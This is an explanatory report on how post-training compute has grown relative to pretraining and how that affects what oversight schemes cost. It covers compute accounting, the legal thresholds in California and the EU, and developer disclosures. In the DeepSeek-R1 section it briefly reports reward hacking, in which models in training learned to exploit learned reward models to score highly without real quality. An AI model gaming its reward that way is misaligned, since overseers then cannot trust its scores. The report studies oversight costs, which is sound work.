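# Post-training compute as a rising share of total training compute, and what it means for the cost of oversight

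## What post-training is and why its cost matters for alignment proposals

Developers build a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train that text predictor to follow instructions, solve problems and behave as they want. Post-training used to take one or two percent as much compute as pretraining, or less. Some developers now report using as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, or more.

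This growth matters because many proposals for making models safer add work to post-training. For example, a scheme that judges the model's behaviour more carefully might double the cost of post-training. That would add 1% to the total training bill if post-training were 1% of it, but 50% if post-training were half. Whether a developer can afford the scheme therefore depends partly on post-training's share of the bill, which is unrelated to how good the scheme is.

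### From predicting text to following instructions

Pretraining is long and uniform. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, an open model from the start of 2026, was trained on about 26 trillion tokens in its first two stages alone, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). This phase produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, was asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog and produced more story prompts instead.

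Many developers then add mid-training, which is further next-token training on selected data. Sources differ on whether it counts as pre-training or post-training. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on several open post-training recipes, labels one early stage of a well-known model "reasoning SFT/mid-training", as if the two were interchangeable. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) also traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

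Post-training proper usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same arithmetic as pretraining but trains the model on good answers to requests. OpenAI's contractors wrote many of the first answers by hand. Xiaomi used millions of samples and had its own specialised models write the responses.

In the older recipes, the next step is learning from human preferences. People compare answers instead of writing them, and a reward model, which scores answers, learns from the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. The training loss for a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l* is −log σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)), where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between two scores thus represents the log odds that a person would prefer one answer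 to the other. The labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward model was trained on noisy comparisons.

When a task has a checkable answer, developers can skip the reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead uses a rule or test, such as checking whether the final number matches the known answer or whether the program passes its unit tests. For tasks without such a check, many developers now use a grader, a language model that judges the answer, often against a written rubric.

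In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. In the on-policy form, which has become common in 2026, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A rollout for a maths question is the reasoning plus the answer, while one for a software agent can be a long session of reading files and running commands. Lambert shows figures from one day of a Microsoft AI training run, when the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

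*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives enough detail to follow a single step. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

1. The training system draws 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each, which makes 512 rollouts. Each may run to 32,768 tokens, and to twice that later in training.
2. A program scores every rollout. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against test cases, and it adds a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
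3. The system compares each rollout with the other answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result is the rollout's "advantage". If 4 of 16 answers earn a score of 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
4. An update to the weights makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less so. A cap limits how far a single update can profit from moving any one token, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

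The run repeated this for 10,400 steps, or roughly 5.3 million rollouts. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If all sixteen answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, no answer stands out and the question teaches nothing, although the developer has still paid to generate them. (DeepSeek generates 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps, and calls that whole batch a "rollout". The narrower sense, one prompt with one completion, is the one that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses.)

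Judging is part of the second item in the list, and it takes almost no compute here because the judge is a short program. A reward model or a grader used instead would have to process every rollout, and a grader may also generate written reasoning.

Papers use the word "critic" for two unrelated things, a value model and a critique model. PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used in 2022, trains a value model alongside the main one to predict how much reward to expect, and each update depends on whether the actual reward was better or worse than predicted. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the value model is often as large as the model in training. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, replaces its prediction with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such runs, estimates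 that dropping the value model frees close to half of a run's memory. A critique model writes out the faults in an answer to help a human or a model judge it. Removing the value model saves a good deal of hardware without reducing oversight, because the value model only predicts the reward that the run already uses.

### How the recipe changed

The 2022 post-training recipe had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 13,000 prompts for the first stage, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third. They kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters even when the main model had 175 billion, partly to save compute. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest model took under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, and they called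 the cost of improving alignment "modest relative to pretraining". That judgement was fair at the time, but it depended on reinforcement learning continuing to use little compute.

By 2024, open recipes had more stages and had begun to make limited use of verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, which Lambert co-wrote, used about a million examples for instruction tuning and another million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on only about 10,000 prompts.

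DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of the recipe in 2025. Its pipeline starts with a small set of reasoning examples and runs reinforcement learning on verifiable problems. A second round of supervised fine-tuning follows, and then more reinforcement learning that mixes verifiable problems with general requests. DeepSeek used no reward models (learned judges) for reasoning tasks because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, models in training learned to exploit them ("reward hacking", a high score without the quality that the score should measure) and retraining them takes substantial compute. For general requests it did use reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure encouraged reward hacking. One of the most influential recipes of the period therefore did most of its reinforcement learning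 with the kind of judge that needs the least compute, partly to save compute.

In 2026 many developers split post-training among specialist models. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes this pattern, which starts with general supervised fine-tuning. Each of several domain teachers then gets its own reinforcement-learning run, and multi-teacher on-policy distillation trains one student from all the teachers. In this last stage the student writes a rollout, and the teacher for that domain scores every token. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3, the score is about +0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.6 and about −1.10 when the teacher gives it 0.1. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas a test of the final answer gives one number for the whole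 rollout.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists in this way, and Lambert counts nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The practice is popular but far from universal. GLM-5's training, for instance, has three stages of reinforcement learning before the distillation.

A cost estimate for a 2026 model may therefore have to include a dozen reinforcement-learning runs and the step that merges them, rather than a single run. Safety alignment is one of MiMo-V2-Flash's specialist domains, so a developer could use an expensive judge for that teacher alone and cheap tests for the coding and search teachers. But what the safety teacher learned reaches the final model only through distillation, and some of it may be lost. On ten of the twelve benchmarks that Xiaomi reports for this stage, the student came within a point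 of its best teacher or beat it, but it fell 3.9 points short on creative writing and 6.3 on a web-browsing test. None of the twelve benchmarks measures safety. Distillation can also erode abilities the student already had. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that Nemotron 3 Ultra's training guards against this by using an earlier copy of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covers.

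### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

People who design alignment proposals worried about cost well before post-training became expensive. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) compared proposals on four criteria, two for safety and two for competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead". A proposal that tripled the cost of training an equally capable model would be less competitive in this sense. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do, so a proposal that made the model noticeably worse at programming would be less competitive even if it added no cost.

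Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness ties the extra cost a developer can afford to the size of its lead and sets no fixed percentage. A developer a year ahead of its rivals might be able to accept a 50% increase that one only a few weeks ahead could not.

In 2020 he counted the expense of reinforcement learning against proposals that relied on it, because plain language modelling was much cheaper. He added that the comparison wouldn't matter if powerful systems needed reinforcement learning anyway. Developers now run it at large scale to gain capability, whatever they think about alignment, so the cost of an alignment proposal should include only what it adds to the run. That added cost still tends to rise with the size of the run, because judging costs tend to grow with the number and length of the rollouts.

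Hubinger saw a related difficulty in debate, a proposal in which two copies of a model argue before a human judge. Human judges are slow, which limits the amount of training data. He suggested training a model to imitate the judge, but warned that this could create new safety problems. Anyone who replaces human labellers with a reward model or a grader faces much the same tradeoff.

The older term for this is "alignment tax". Wiktionary's earliest citation is a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its meaning has varied. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used it for lost performance, as did Ouyang and colleagues, whose model got worse at some standard language tests until they mixed pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT,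 later distinguished three meanings in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: a performance tax, a development tax (researchers' time, human feedback, compute) and a time-to-deployment tax. The compute that an oversight scheme adds to training is part of the development tax.

Leike also roughly guessed that InstructGPT's full development cost was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's, several times the share based on compute alone. Staff and labellers accounted for much of the difference. Elsewhere in the post, he applied the arithmetic of the doubling example above to using AI for alignment research. If the work costs 1% of a new system's budget before the tax, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. Reasoning of this kind made heavy oversight look affordable, but it holds only while the starting figure is small.

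### Why oversight mostly enters in post-training

An oversight scheme, broadly defined, is any procedure added to training that judges or shapes behaviour better than the cheapest available reward would. Pretraining gives such a scheme little to work on, because the text already exists, the target is always the next token, and the model has not yet done anything a judge could approve or reject. Reinforcement learning, however, needs a score for each rollout, so a developer who wants better judgement can change the source of that score, for example by replacing a rule with a grader or by giving the grader a critique model to help it. Reward modelling and debate both work this way. A developer can also try several versions from one base model without repeating pretraining.

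Some methods act before post-training. Ouyang and colleagues describe 2021 work in which Ngo and colleagues used a language model to find and remove pretraining documents that closely matched a set of harmful trigger phrases. Models trained on the remaining text produced less harmful output but were slightly worse at language modelling. The compute needed for such filtering depends on the size of the pretraining corpus, so it does not grow when a developer lengthens its reinforcement-learning runs.

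## Choosing what to count: operations, chip time or money, and where the boundaries lie

Post-training's share of a model's training compute depends on the unit chosen and the activities counted. Either choice can change the share severalfold, and developers often publish a percentage without explaining what they counted.

### Counting operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Two rules of thumb cover most of the work. Let *N* be the number of active parameters, meaning the weights that a model uses for each token (in many current models, only a fraction of the total), and let *D* be the number of tokens. Then:

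- reading or generating *D* tokens takes about 2*ND* FLOP
- training on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOP

The 2 comes from one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, as OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. According to *CWM* (2025), a report on an open coding model, this pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs, so it adds 4 to the 2.

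Reinforcement learning uses both rules. The model generates a rollout at 2*N* per token and then trains on it at 6*N*, for a total of 8*N*. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, use this figure for small language models trained on chess, and raise it to 10*N* when a reference copy of the model also processes every rollout. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also gives 10*N*, but there the extra pass is the model in training processing its own rollout again to recompute each token's probability. A run with both extra passes would need 12*N*.

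All of these figures leave out attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Its cost per token grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) omits this cost for models whose width (the size of the internal vector for each token) is much larger than a twelfth of the text length. Its formulas imply that the omitted cost in a standard transformer is about *S*/(12*d*) times the counted cost, where *S* is the text length in tokens and *d* is the width. For a width of 8,192, that is 4% on pretraining texts of 4,096 tokens but a third on rollouts of 32,768 tokens, the first length limit in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. The short rules therefore undercount reinforcement learning more than pretraining, although designs that limit how far back attention reaches reduce the gap.

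Consider an invented model with 100 billion active parameters:

- Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Reinforcement learning on 1.5 trillion rollout tokens, with a simple rule as the judge, takes 8 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the rest of post-training is small enough to ignore, post-training uses 20% as much compute as pretraining.

### Ratio and share

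That 20% is a ratio, *r*, of post-training to pretraining. Post-training's share of the two together, *s*, is *r*/(1 + *r*), or about 17% here. When the two stages are equal, *r* is 100% and *s* is 50%, and when *r* is 300%, *s* is 75%. A share can't exceed 100%, so any figure above that must be a ratio.

Sources mix shares and ratios, sometimes within a single article. One example is a 2025 article that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, published with policy writers from Google DeepMind. It puts pretraining at 90–99% of total training compute in earlier models, which is a share, but later estimates the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 at under 10% of pretraining compute, which is a ratio. The difference is small at that size, because a ratio of 10% is a share of about 9%. It matters more for recent models. If a developer puts post-training at "50%", doubling the cost of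 post-training would raise the total bill by half if the figure is a share, but only by a third if it is a ratio.

### Chip time and money

Developers pay for chips by the hour, whether or not the chips are doing useful arithmetic. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, and it links the two units:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Generating text uses chips inefficiently. The model writes a rollout one token at a time, and the chips must reload the weights from memory for each token. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on rollout speed. A learning step processes many tokens at once, so its speed depends mostly on arithmetic, as *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) notes. Developers generate many rollouts in parallel so that each load of the weights serves all of them,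 but the rollouts finish at different times. In one step that *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured on an 8-billion-parameter model, 99% of the rollouts finished within 30 seconds and the last took about 123 seconds, so for most of the step the chips were processing at most 1% of the rollouts.

Generation is only a quarter of the FLOP under the rules above (2*N* out of 8*N*), but *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured it at 65–72% of the time for each training step.

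In the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. The table applies similar figures to the invented model, with pretraining at 25%. It also assumes a chip that peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to the peak Denain and Wu use.

| Unit | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio (*r*) | Share (*s*) |
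|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 17% |
| GPU-hours, reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation | 6.7 million | 3.3 million | 50% | 33% |
| GPU-hours, reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation | 6.7 million | 6.7 million | 100% | 50% |
| GPU-hours, reinforcement learning at 1% utilisation | 6.7 million | 33 million | 500% | 83% |

Every row describes the same training run. Multiplying a FLOP ratio by pretraining utilisation and dividing by reinforcement-learning utilisation converts it to GPU-hours. The last row is there because the article's main text gives the 5–20% range, but its appendix describes a simulation with 1–10% for reinforcement learning. Few developers publish their utilisation, so outsiders converting between units have to accept an error of at least a factor of two.

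Denain and Wu put the price of a GPU-hour at $1.50 to $3.00. At $2, the second row of the table comes to about $13 million for pretraining and $7 million for reinforcement learning. Each stage's share of the money matches its share of GPU-hours if a GPU-hour costs the same in both stages, but the shares differ if a developer generates rollouts on older, cheaper chips. The chip in the article also has a peak speed about 50% higher with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so a developer who can use 8-bit numbers gets the same number of operations for less money.

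Shen and colleagues measured compute in FLOP because time also depends on how well engineers have set up each stage, which makes it a noisier basis for comparing methods. They accept that time is the better measure of what a run costs. GPU-hours or money is therefore the natural unit for the cost of oversight, while scaling laws and legal thresholds mostly use FLOP. Comparing figures in different units can mislead, and it isn't always possible to tell which unit a developer meant. Readers of xAI's figures for Grok 4, for instance, have disagreed over whether its two stages were equal in FLOP or only in GPU time.

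### Where to draw the boundaries

Mid-training uses the same arithmetic as pretraining and uses chips about as efficiently, which is a good reason to count it as pretraining, although its selected data and purpose can be closer to post-training. Suppose the invented developer adds a trillion tokens of mid-training, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The ratio is then 18% if mid-training counts as pretraining and 30% if it counts as post-training. Someone estimating the cost of oversight should probably count it as pretraining, because it produces no rollouts to judge.

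A compute count also needs a rule for wasted work. Developers discard many rollouts before the learning step, for example when every answer to a question is right. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2*N* for every token the model samples and another 6*N* only for the tokens it learns from. If a developer discards half of its rollouts, counting 8*N* on the surviving half misses a fifth of the compute. Whole runs that fail and start again are harder to classify, because they belong in an account of what the developer spent but not in an estimate of what it would cost to repeat a recipe that works. An expensive grader adds to the cost of failed runs as well as successful ones.

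Specialist teachers can change the answer more than anything else on this list. Suppose the invented developer replaces its single reinforcement-learning run with ten specialists, which together use 1.2 trillion rollout tokens at 8*N* each, and then distils them into one student over 200 billion tokens. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* counts this kind of distillation as 10*N* per token for the student and 2*N* for the teacher that reads each token, or 12*N* when they are the same size. The specialists take 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP and the distillation 2.4 × 10²³, for the same total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ as before. But counting only the final student's training would lower the ratio from 20% to 4%. If the specialists exist only to train this student, all of their compute belongs in its post-training. The case for leaving a teacher out, or counting only part of its compute,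 is stronger when the developer had already built it as a product in its own right.

Synthetic data also complicates the count. Epoch AI estimates that using GPT-4o to generate the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining phi-4. A model's developer pays for such data, so a full account would include it in whichever stage uses it. But outsiders rarely know how much text a developer generated and threw away, and Epoch AI leaves synthetic data out of its estimates of training compute.

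A company that post-trains someone else's open base model spends nothing on pretraining. Post-training is 100% of its training bill, even if it is only 2% of all the compute behind the finished model, so an oversight scheme that doubles post-training doubles that bill. Total compute, including pretraining, is still the right measure for estimating how capable the model might be. When several products within one company share a base model, charging the full pretraining cost to each product counts it several times. Denain and Wu count a shared base only once.

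All of these boundaries concern the compute behind one model. A company's total research compute is much larger, because it includes experiments, abandoned ideas and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about 10% to 23% of research compute spending at the three companies they studied. A post-training share of 50% for one model therefore doesn't mean that its developer uses half of its research compute for post-training.

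### How the law counts

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so reinforcement learning counts in full. The definition has no formula for the total and no rule for synthetic data, teacher models or reward models. It is also not entirely clear how the law treats a company that modifies someone else's model, because the model's total includes the original run, while the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The definitions may change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by January 1,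 2027 and every year after, according to the archive copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities and to estimate the total to within 30%.

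| Compute used for | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | Include |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Include |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Include |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | May leave out |
| Training the teachers used in distillation | May leave out |
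| Training reward models and value models | May leave out |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | May leave out |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | May leave out |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | May leave out |

Oddly, a developer that merges the weights of its ten specialists has to count their training, but one that distils the same specialists into a student may leave it out. Much of the post-training compute in a 2026 recipe could therefore be missing from the legal total. The training of a reward model may also be missing, although it can be a large part of an oversight scheme. The guidelines don't specifically list running a reward model or grader on rollouts during training, but the general rule seems to cover it, at least when the scores help make the model more capable.

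Developers can estimate the total from the model's design, for instance with the 6*ND* rule, or from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time, the peak speed and the utilisation. For reinforcement learning, a developer that uses the hardware method and guesses its utilisation from a range as wide as 5–20% could easily miss the 30% margin. The Commission's footnote to the 6*ND* rule mistakenly applies the one-twelfth test from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to the number of parameters instead of the width, so every model with billions of parameters passes, however long its rollouts are.

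The Commission treats later modifications differently depending on who makes them. It considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run, and counts everything the model's own developer does afterwards as part of the same model. Post-training can therefore push a model over the threshold months after pretraining ends. A model pretrained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cross it if post-training used more than 25% as much compute as pretraining.

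Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the test is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to meet this test. But for a company that starts from an open base model, the test measures the post-training ratio. A company that gave the invented base model its 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning would be at 20%, below the one-third limit, but a run twice as long would put it at 40%, above it.

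The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also predate legislators' 2026 changes to the Act, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) mentions in an October 2026 update.

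### Why one total can mislead

Both laws add pretraining and post-training compute together. In their joint article, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind argue that this sum is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

Their main reason is that a FLOP of one kind of training can improve a model far more than a FLOP of another. They compare GPT-4o with o1, which they believe OpenAI built on top of it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. They estimate that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and they think the same amount of further pretraining would have changed almost nothing. The comparison is suggestive, but o1 also thinks for much longer before it answers, so some of the gain comes from compute at the time of use, which training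 totals don't include.

They also point out that the sum omits work such as distillation, synthetic data and reward models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A regulator who counted only the compute used to train the student would badly underestimate the student's abilities. Tools also matter, because a model with web search or a coding environment can do things it can't do alone.

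Total training compute is also a weak basis for estimating the cost of oversight, because two models with the same total can have very different post-training shares. An estimate needs separate figures for pre-training and post-training, and preferably for the teachers and reward models as well.

Training compute is useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look, even if the total is a poor measure of how capable each one is. Developers allocate most of it before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable across companies. Epoch AI doesn't conclude that regulators should stop counting it.

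## Finding the share from what developers disclose

A few developers have published figures that let outsiders work out post-training's share of training compute. The shares range from about 0.2% to as much as 85%. The figures use different units and leave out different things, so readers can't compare them directly.

### InstructGPT and the argument that alignment is cheap

Ouyang and colleagues reported the compute for the largest InstructGPT model in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Post-training compute was therefore 64.9 ÷ 3,640, or 1.8%, of pretraining compute, and its share of the total also rounds to 1.8%.

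The 60 petaflop/s-days include some ordinary next-token training, because the version measured had pretraining text mixed into its reinforcement learning. The two figures leave out training the reward model, which took very little compute in 2022. Even with nine answers to each of the 33,000 prompts and 1,000 tokens per answer, one pass through that data takes a 6-billion-parameter model only about 0.1 petaflop/s-days. The figures also leave out the labellers' time, which was a much larger omission, as Leike's higher estimate of the full development cost suggests.

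Training on human feedback had made the model more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would have, for under 2% of the compute. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones, at least at that time and for the tasks that OpenAI's customers brought. They also wanted alignment to cost little because developers might not adopt an expensive technique, and would then have an incentive to use capable models that nobody had aligned.

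But if post-training improves models so much for its cost, developers have good reason to do more of it, and they did. Much of the added training was in reasoning and coding.

### DeepSeek-V3

At the end of 2024 post-training could still be tiny. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the cost into GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and prices them at $2 each:

- pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or $5.328 million
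- extending the length of text that the model can handle took 119,000, or $238,000
- post-training took 5,000, or $10,000

DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 of these chips, so 5,000 GPU-hours is about two and a half hours on the whole cluster. If the context extension counts as pretraining, the ratio and the share are both 0.18%. Counting it as post-training would raise the ratio to 4.7%.

V3's post-training share is a tenth of InstructGPT's, mostly because pretraining compute grew tenfold. The amount of post-training compute was probably similar. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6*ND* rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. At the same number of operations per GPU-hour, V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training would be about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP (64.9 petaflop/s-days) for InstructGPT. The true figure for V3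 is likely lower, since reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

DeepSeek excluded earlier research and small-scale experiments from the total. More importantly for the post-training share, the 5,000 GPU-hours don't appear to include training the DeepSeek-R1 series model from which V3 learned much of its reasoning by distillation. The compute used to train R1-Zero, the reasoning model described next, can serve as a rough estimate of the missing amount. Adding it would raise V3's ratio from about 0.2% to nearly 4%.

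### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from V3's base model. Its reinforcement learning used about 100,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.664 million for pretraining, or 3.6% of the two combined. V3's own post-training used one-twentieth as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

Dividing the run's GPU time by its 5.3 million rollouts gives about 68 seconds per rollout, or 4 cents at $2 an hour. That covers generating the rollout, learning from it, and judging it with only a short program. A grader that used another 4 cents of GPU time on each rollout would have doubled the cost of this run but added less than 4% to the combined cost of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

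R1-Zero was a research model. The 100,000 GPU-hours don't cover the longer pipeline that produced DeepSeek-R1, so 3.75% is too low for the project as a whole.

### Grok 4

The first suggestion that post-training compute had caught up with pretraining compute came in July 2025 from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The opening slide of its launch presentation, read literally, showed as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. It also showed the same amount of pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI's written announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a 200,000-GPU cluster, with over ten times as much compute as before. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* put the increase at tenfold over Grok 3.

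The written announcement gives no amount of compute for either stage and no unit for comparing them, and the claim of parity could mean at least three things.

**Equal FLOP.** If post-training uses as many operations as pretraining, the ratio of the two is 100% and post-training's share of the total is 50%. Its share of chip time would be 71–83% at the utilisation rates in the invented example, which are 25% for pretraining and 5–10% for reinforcement learning.

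If post-training and pretraining took equal GPU time, post-training's share of GPU time is 50%, but it used only 20–40% as many FLOP as pretraining, or 17–29% of the total. xAI's prices provide a rough check. It charged five times as much for a token Grok 4 wrote as for one it read. If the difference reflects how much longer writing occupies the chips, equal GPU time would mean that post-training used about a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining, the bottom of the 20–40% range.

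A developer that describes its post-training as "pretraining scale" could mean that it used a cluster of similar size, or that the compute was of the same order of magnitude. The two compute totals need not be equal, so post-training's share could be well below half in either unit.

The first two readings differ less in what they imply for the cost of oversight than they appear to, because on both, reinforcement learning took at least half of the chip time that xAI paid for. The doubt comes mainly from the third reading, which xAI's public statements don't rule out.

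The tenfold increase also implies that Grok 3 used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, if Grok 4 used equal amounts for each stage and the two models had the same pretraining. This estimate depends on the same slide, so it is no more certain than the claim of parity.

xAI also credits new infrastructure and algorithms with making its training six times as compute-efficient. Ten times the compute may therefore have bought considerably more than ten times the training.

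### DeepSeek-V3.2

Later in 2025, DeepSeek named too little post-training compute as one of three reasons open models had fallen behind closed ones on hard tasks. To address this, it used a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost", according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Post-training was therefore over 9% of the combined total.

The sentence doesn't specify a unit, though DeepSeek's earlier accounts used GPU-hours. It also leaves open which pretraining the 10% refers to. V3.2 has the same number of active parameters as V3, and DeepSeek began from an existing checkpoint and gave it another 944 billion tokens of continued pretraining to fit a new attention design. There are two candidates for the denominator:

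- If it is V3's original pretraining, 10% is about 266,000 GPU-hours, which is 53 times V3's post-training and 2.7 times R1-Zero's.
- If it is only the continued pretraining, V3's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens gives about 170,000 for that stage. Ten percent would be 17,000, a sixth of what R1-Zero used.

The first is much more plausible. DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning to train specialists in six domains, then trained the final model for thousands more steps. It's hard to see how this training could have used only a sixth as much compute as R1-Zero, or why DeepSeek would present so small a budget as a major expansion.

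It isn't clear whether the budget includes the specialists, which generated the training data for the final model. If DeepSeek left them out, the true ratio could be well above 10%.

The budget probably includes some expensive judging. DeepSeek used rules for reasoning and agent tasks, but for general tasks it used a grader with a separate rubric for each prompt. An extra oversight scheme would partly replace this judging, so it would add less to the budget than its full price.

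### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a code editor with AI agents and a series of coding models called Composer. Its announcement *Introducing Composer 1.5* has the plainest claim that post-training used more compute than pretraining. It says the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model. If post-training used more compute than pretraining, the ratio of the two is over 100% and post-training's share of the total is over 50%. The announcement doesn't name the base model or specify whether "compute" means FLOP or GPU time.

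The factor of 20 also gives a rough ratio for the earlier model, Composer 1. If nearly all of the post-training was reinforcement learning, that ratio was at least about 5%. Cursor raised it to more than 100% within a few months.

A chart on Cursor's *Composer* page divides Composer 2.5's compute between Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's own work. Kimi K2 and K2.5 are open models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Cursor started from K2.5. According to the caption, 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL". This is a share of the total, so the ratio of that compute to the rest is 85 ÷ 15, or 567%.

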